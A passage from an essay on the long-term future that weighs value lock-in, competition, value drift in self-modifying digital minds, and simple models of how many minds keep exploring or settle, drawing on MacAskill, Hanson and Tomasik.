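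Technological maturity could either protect a settled state or endanger it, depending on whether the state had rivals. MacAskill's point that there would be no new inventions to upset the existing order applies to a state without rivals. Assadi observes that rapid change now lets inefficient customs survive, because no way of life stays the most competitive for long enough to replace all the others. Once technology stopped changing, the most competitive way of life would have time to replace its rivals.

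Assadi thinks any of three conditions could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong agreements between powers, or a large advantage for defence. As an example of an agreement, he cites fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who in the 1970s divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them, moved along one spot each day and policed the system themselves. Minds that wanted a quiet eternity might likewise agree not to outgrow one another. If none of the three conditions held, it is hard to see what would prevent an evolutionary future. If each condition had an even chance of holding given that the others had failed, the chance that none would hold is one in eight. Assadi doesn't defend any particular figure, but he argues that anyone who dismisses the possibility must be very confident that at least one of the three will hold.

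### Drift and errors

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson objects that an immortal mind need not have stable values. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change. Software also degrades over time, even though it doesn't age as bodies do.

Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation*, compares a preserved goal to a hole on a golf course. A ball that rolls around long enough may fall in and stay there until something knocks it out. But he gives several reasons why an advanced civilisation might never preserve its goals. It might be a society of interacting parts, with no single place where anyone could find and protect its goals. Digital minds would also be much easier to edit than brains, which could make their values change faster.

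Self-improvement creates a further problem. Tomasik cites Yudkowsky's remark that if each change a mind makes to itself has an independent chance of damaging its goals, a billion changes will almost certainly damage them. For the goals to have a 90% chance of surviving a billion changes, the risk from each must be only about one in ten billion. Yudkowsky therefore wants such minds to prove each change safe before making it. Tomasik doubts that the learning systems that currently look most likely to lead to AGI could do this.

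This problem is worse for a mind that keeps exploring than for one that stays in a single state. An explorer with fixed values may have to keep enlarging itself to find new things worth learning, and each change could alter those values. An unchanging mind could stop modifying itself and rely on simple machines to correct errors in its data, so its experience would be easier to preserve than the explorer's values.

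Random change can also lead to lock-in. Tomasik discusses an argument by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, that people who own machines could keep their share of influence because the machines would adopt their owners' values. Christiano accepts that some owners would invest better or have more luck than others, and says that each owner's share would stay the same only on average. But a share that is constant on average can still end at nothing or everything. Suppose two players have 10 and 90 coins and repeatedly bet one coin on a fair toss. It takes 900 tosses on average for one of them to win all the coins. The poorer player has a 10 per cent chance of winning, so his expected share stays at 10 per cent. A set of values could take over a civilisation in the same way, even if nobody imposed it and it had no competitive advantage.

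### Discoveries that change what a goal requires

A mind could also keep its goal but learn something that changes what the goal requires. Suppose it wants as much pleasure as possible and has filled a galaxy with identical blissful computers. It then becomes convinced that identical brains share a single experience, which Bostrom calls Unification. By its own standard, nearly all of its work has been useless, and it should start making the computers slightly different from one another.

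The mind could guard against this by making one exact design its goal, so that it would build those computers whatever it learned about experience. But then it would keep building them even after discovering that they felt nothing. Or it could refuse to think about questions that might unsettle its goal. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a 2026 essay from Forethought, suggests that a dictator could similarly choose never to find out what is good if knowing would change his preferences. But it is hard to know in advance which thoughts to avoid. An argument about computer maintenance may end up undermining a theory of pleasure, and a mind that blocked every such argument might not be able to maintain its computers.

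### What a single dominant power would remove

A power that ruled everything could end competition between states and forbid its subjects to multiply without limit. It could also spread its backups over many stars, which would protect it from most natural disasters. It would find it harder to stop its values from drifting, because its parts would have their own errors and perhaps ambitions, and no outsider would be there to notice the change. It would be as exposed to unsettling discoveries as anyone else, though it could suppress them more easily.

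A world government couldn't remove rivals from beyond its territory. Hanson expects any civilisation that starts on Earth to meet expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Even a government that had ruled humanity perfectly until then would have to compete with them. It also couldn't outlast its supply of usable energy. Assadi adds that even a million-year world government would have ruled for only a small part of the time that the Earth remains habitable.

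Stability of this kind could also do more harm than good. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but would make all later civilisation 5 per cent less valuable by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control. If a future without that government would be worth 100 provided humanity survived, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) objects that MacAskill treats technology as the cause of lock-in and neglects the institutions that prevent empire and keep cultures diverse. The objection has some force because whether one power comes to rule everything depends on politics as well as technology. It also suggests that people could design institutions to keep a civilisation varied, not only to stop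 it changing.

### If every explorer eventually settles

A settled state need not last for ever to dominate the future, as long as minds enter it much more easily than they leave. The following model is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real rates. Suppose each exploring mind has a chance $e$ each year of entering a state that it can never leave, whether by choice or by accident. The share still exploring after $t$ years is

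$$(1-e)^t.$$

With $e=0.001$, half the minds are still exploring after about 693 years, and about one in 22,000 after ten thousand years. If $e$ stays the same, every mind eventually settles, however small $e$ is.

But $e$ might fall as minds learned to avoid traps. If it started at 0.001 and halved every thousand years, about 13.5 per cent of minds would never settle. Nor would every settled state be inescapable. If a settled mind had a chance $d$ each year of leaving, the share of minds exploring would approach

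$$\frac{d}{d+e}.$$

If $d$ were a tenth of $e$, about 9 per cent of minds would be exploring at any time. Each mind would be settled for most of its life, but it would always return to exploring eventually.

The picture changes again if explorers multiply. Suppose no one can leave a settled state, but each year the explorers first increase their number by a fraction $g$ by copying themselves. Their number grows whenever

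$$(1+g)(1-e)>1.$$

With $e=0.001$ and $g=0.002$, the number of explorers doubles about every 695 years, even though half of any group of explorers settles within 693 years. The civilisation therefore never reaches a final state, although each individual eventually does. If settled minds don't copy themselves, explorers will eventually make up almost exactly half the population.

This growth is an average, so a small group could still die out by chance. If copying happens at random at the same rates, one explorer's line has an even chance of dying out, while the chance that ten separate lines all die out is about one in a thousand. Selection would also change the population. Suppose 99.9 per cent of explorers have an $e$ of 0.001, the rest have an $e$ of 0.0001, and copies inherit their original's $e$. After about 7,700 years, those with the lower $e$ would make up half of the remaining explorers.

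In the long run, the outcome would depend on resources, because $g$ can't stay above zero without more matter and energy. A civilisation expanding in all directions at a constant speed gains territory in proportion to $t^3$. If settled minds kept their energy for ever and new explorers filled each new region, the number of explorers would keep rising, but their share of the population would shrink to about 9 per cent after 30,000 years and 0.1 per cent after three million years. Once no more territory was within reach, their number would also fall. After about 41,000 years, even a billion billion explorers would have dwindled to about one.

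But if settled minds eventually gave up their energy, or needed very little of it, new explorers could replace them and the civilisation could go on exploring without new territory. Whether it stopped exploring would depend partly on its property laws, particularly on whether a settled mind could keep its share of the energy for ever.

### Keeping the choice open

If some states really are inescapable, there is an argument for delaying entry to them, since a mind that keeps exploring can still choose one later. MacAskill reasons similarly about civilisation. In passages of *What We Owe the Future* that Hanson quotes, he proposes a "long reflection", in which a society safe from catastrophe might spend many centuries working out what is good before doing anything irreversible. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests more immediate measures, such as major treaties that lapse unless governments renew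 them and a temporary ban on settling space.

The argument assumes that a mind that keeps exploring can still choose the final state later. In the model, though, it may fall into a worse trap first. A rival may take the energy it was relying on, or exploring may corrupt its values so that it no longer wants the state it would once have chosen, or wants something terrible.

Suppose the best state a mind knows would be worth $V$ a year, and a further search has a probability $p$ of finding one worth $V^+$. The search also has a probability $c$ of corrupting the mind, so that it ends in a state worth only $W$ by its original values. If the mind will live for $H$ years after the search, searching is better than settling when

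$$p(V^+-V)H>c(V-W)H+D,$$

where $D$ is the value lost through delay. As before, this loss hardly matters to a mind with a very long future. The expected cost of corruption grows with $H$, so it is a much more serious reason to stop.

In the earlier example of a thousand-year search, the mind had a one in 50,000 chance of improving its state from 100 to 101. Even a one in five million chance of corruption that left it with nothing of value would cancel the expected gain. But a mind that saw a one in a hundred chance of finding a state twice as good could accept a one in a hundred chance of such corruption. The case for exploring is therefore strong while a mind might still be badly wrong about what is best, and weak once only small improvements remain.

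Corruption is hard to define, because a mind that learns something important may change its values for good reasons. A mind that already values being open to good arguments can allow for this, and should worry only about changes that come from manipulation, damage or accident.

MacAskill notes that the fear of corruption can also be an argument for lock-in. A democrat might want to fix liberal values permanently to avoid the risk of a later fascist regime, but a fascist could use the same reasoning against democracy. Fear of losing one's values is not evidence that they are worth keeping, so it supports lock-in only for someone who already has good reason to trust them.

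MacAskill also accepts what he calls the lock-in paradox, that a society may have to lock in some institutions, such as free speech, to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to enforce a long reflection could also impose its own values for ever. He thinks such a power would make values converge faster than competition would. This is a real danger, but competition could also close off options, so relying on it is not a safe way to keep the choice open.

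The argument for waiting would also apply every year, so a mind that always followed it would never enter the state it was keeping available. Such a mind needs a stopping rule, as in the earlier examples of exploration, but one that also accounts for the risk of corruption.

A single mind might not have to choose all at once. It could set a timer to wake it from bliss every thousand years, but this would help only if it woke with the judgement it had before. If it still wanted only bliss, it would go straight back. It could also copy itself and let one copy settle while the other explored. Each copy would live only one of the two lives, but the explorer could wake the other if it found something better.
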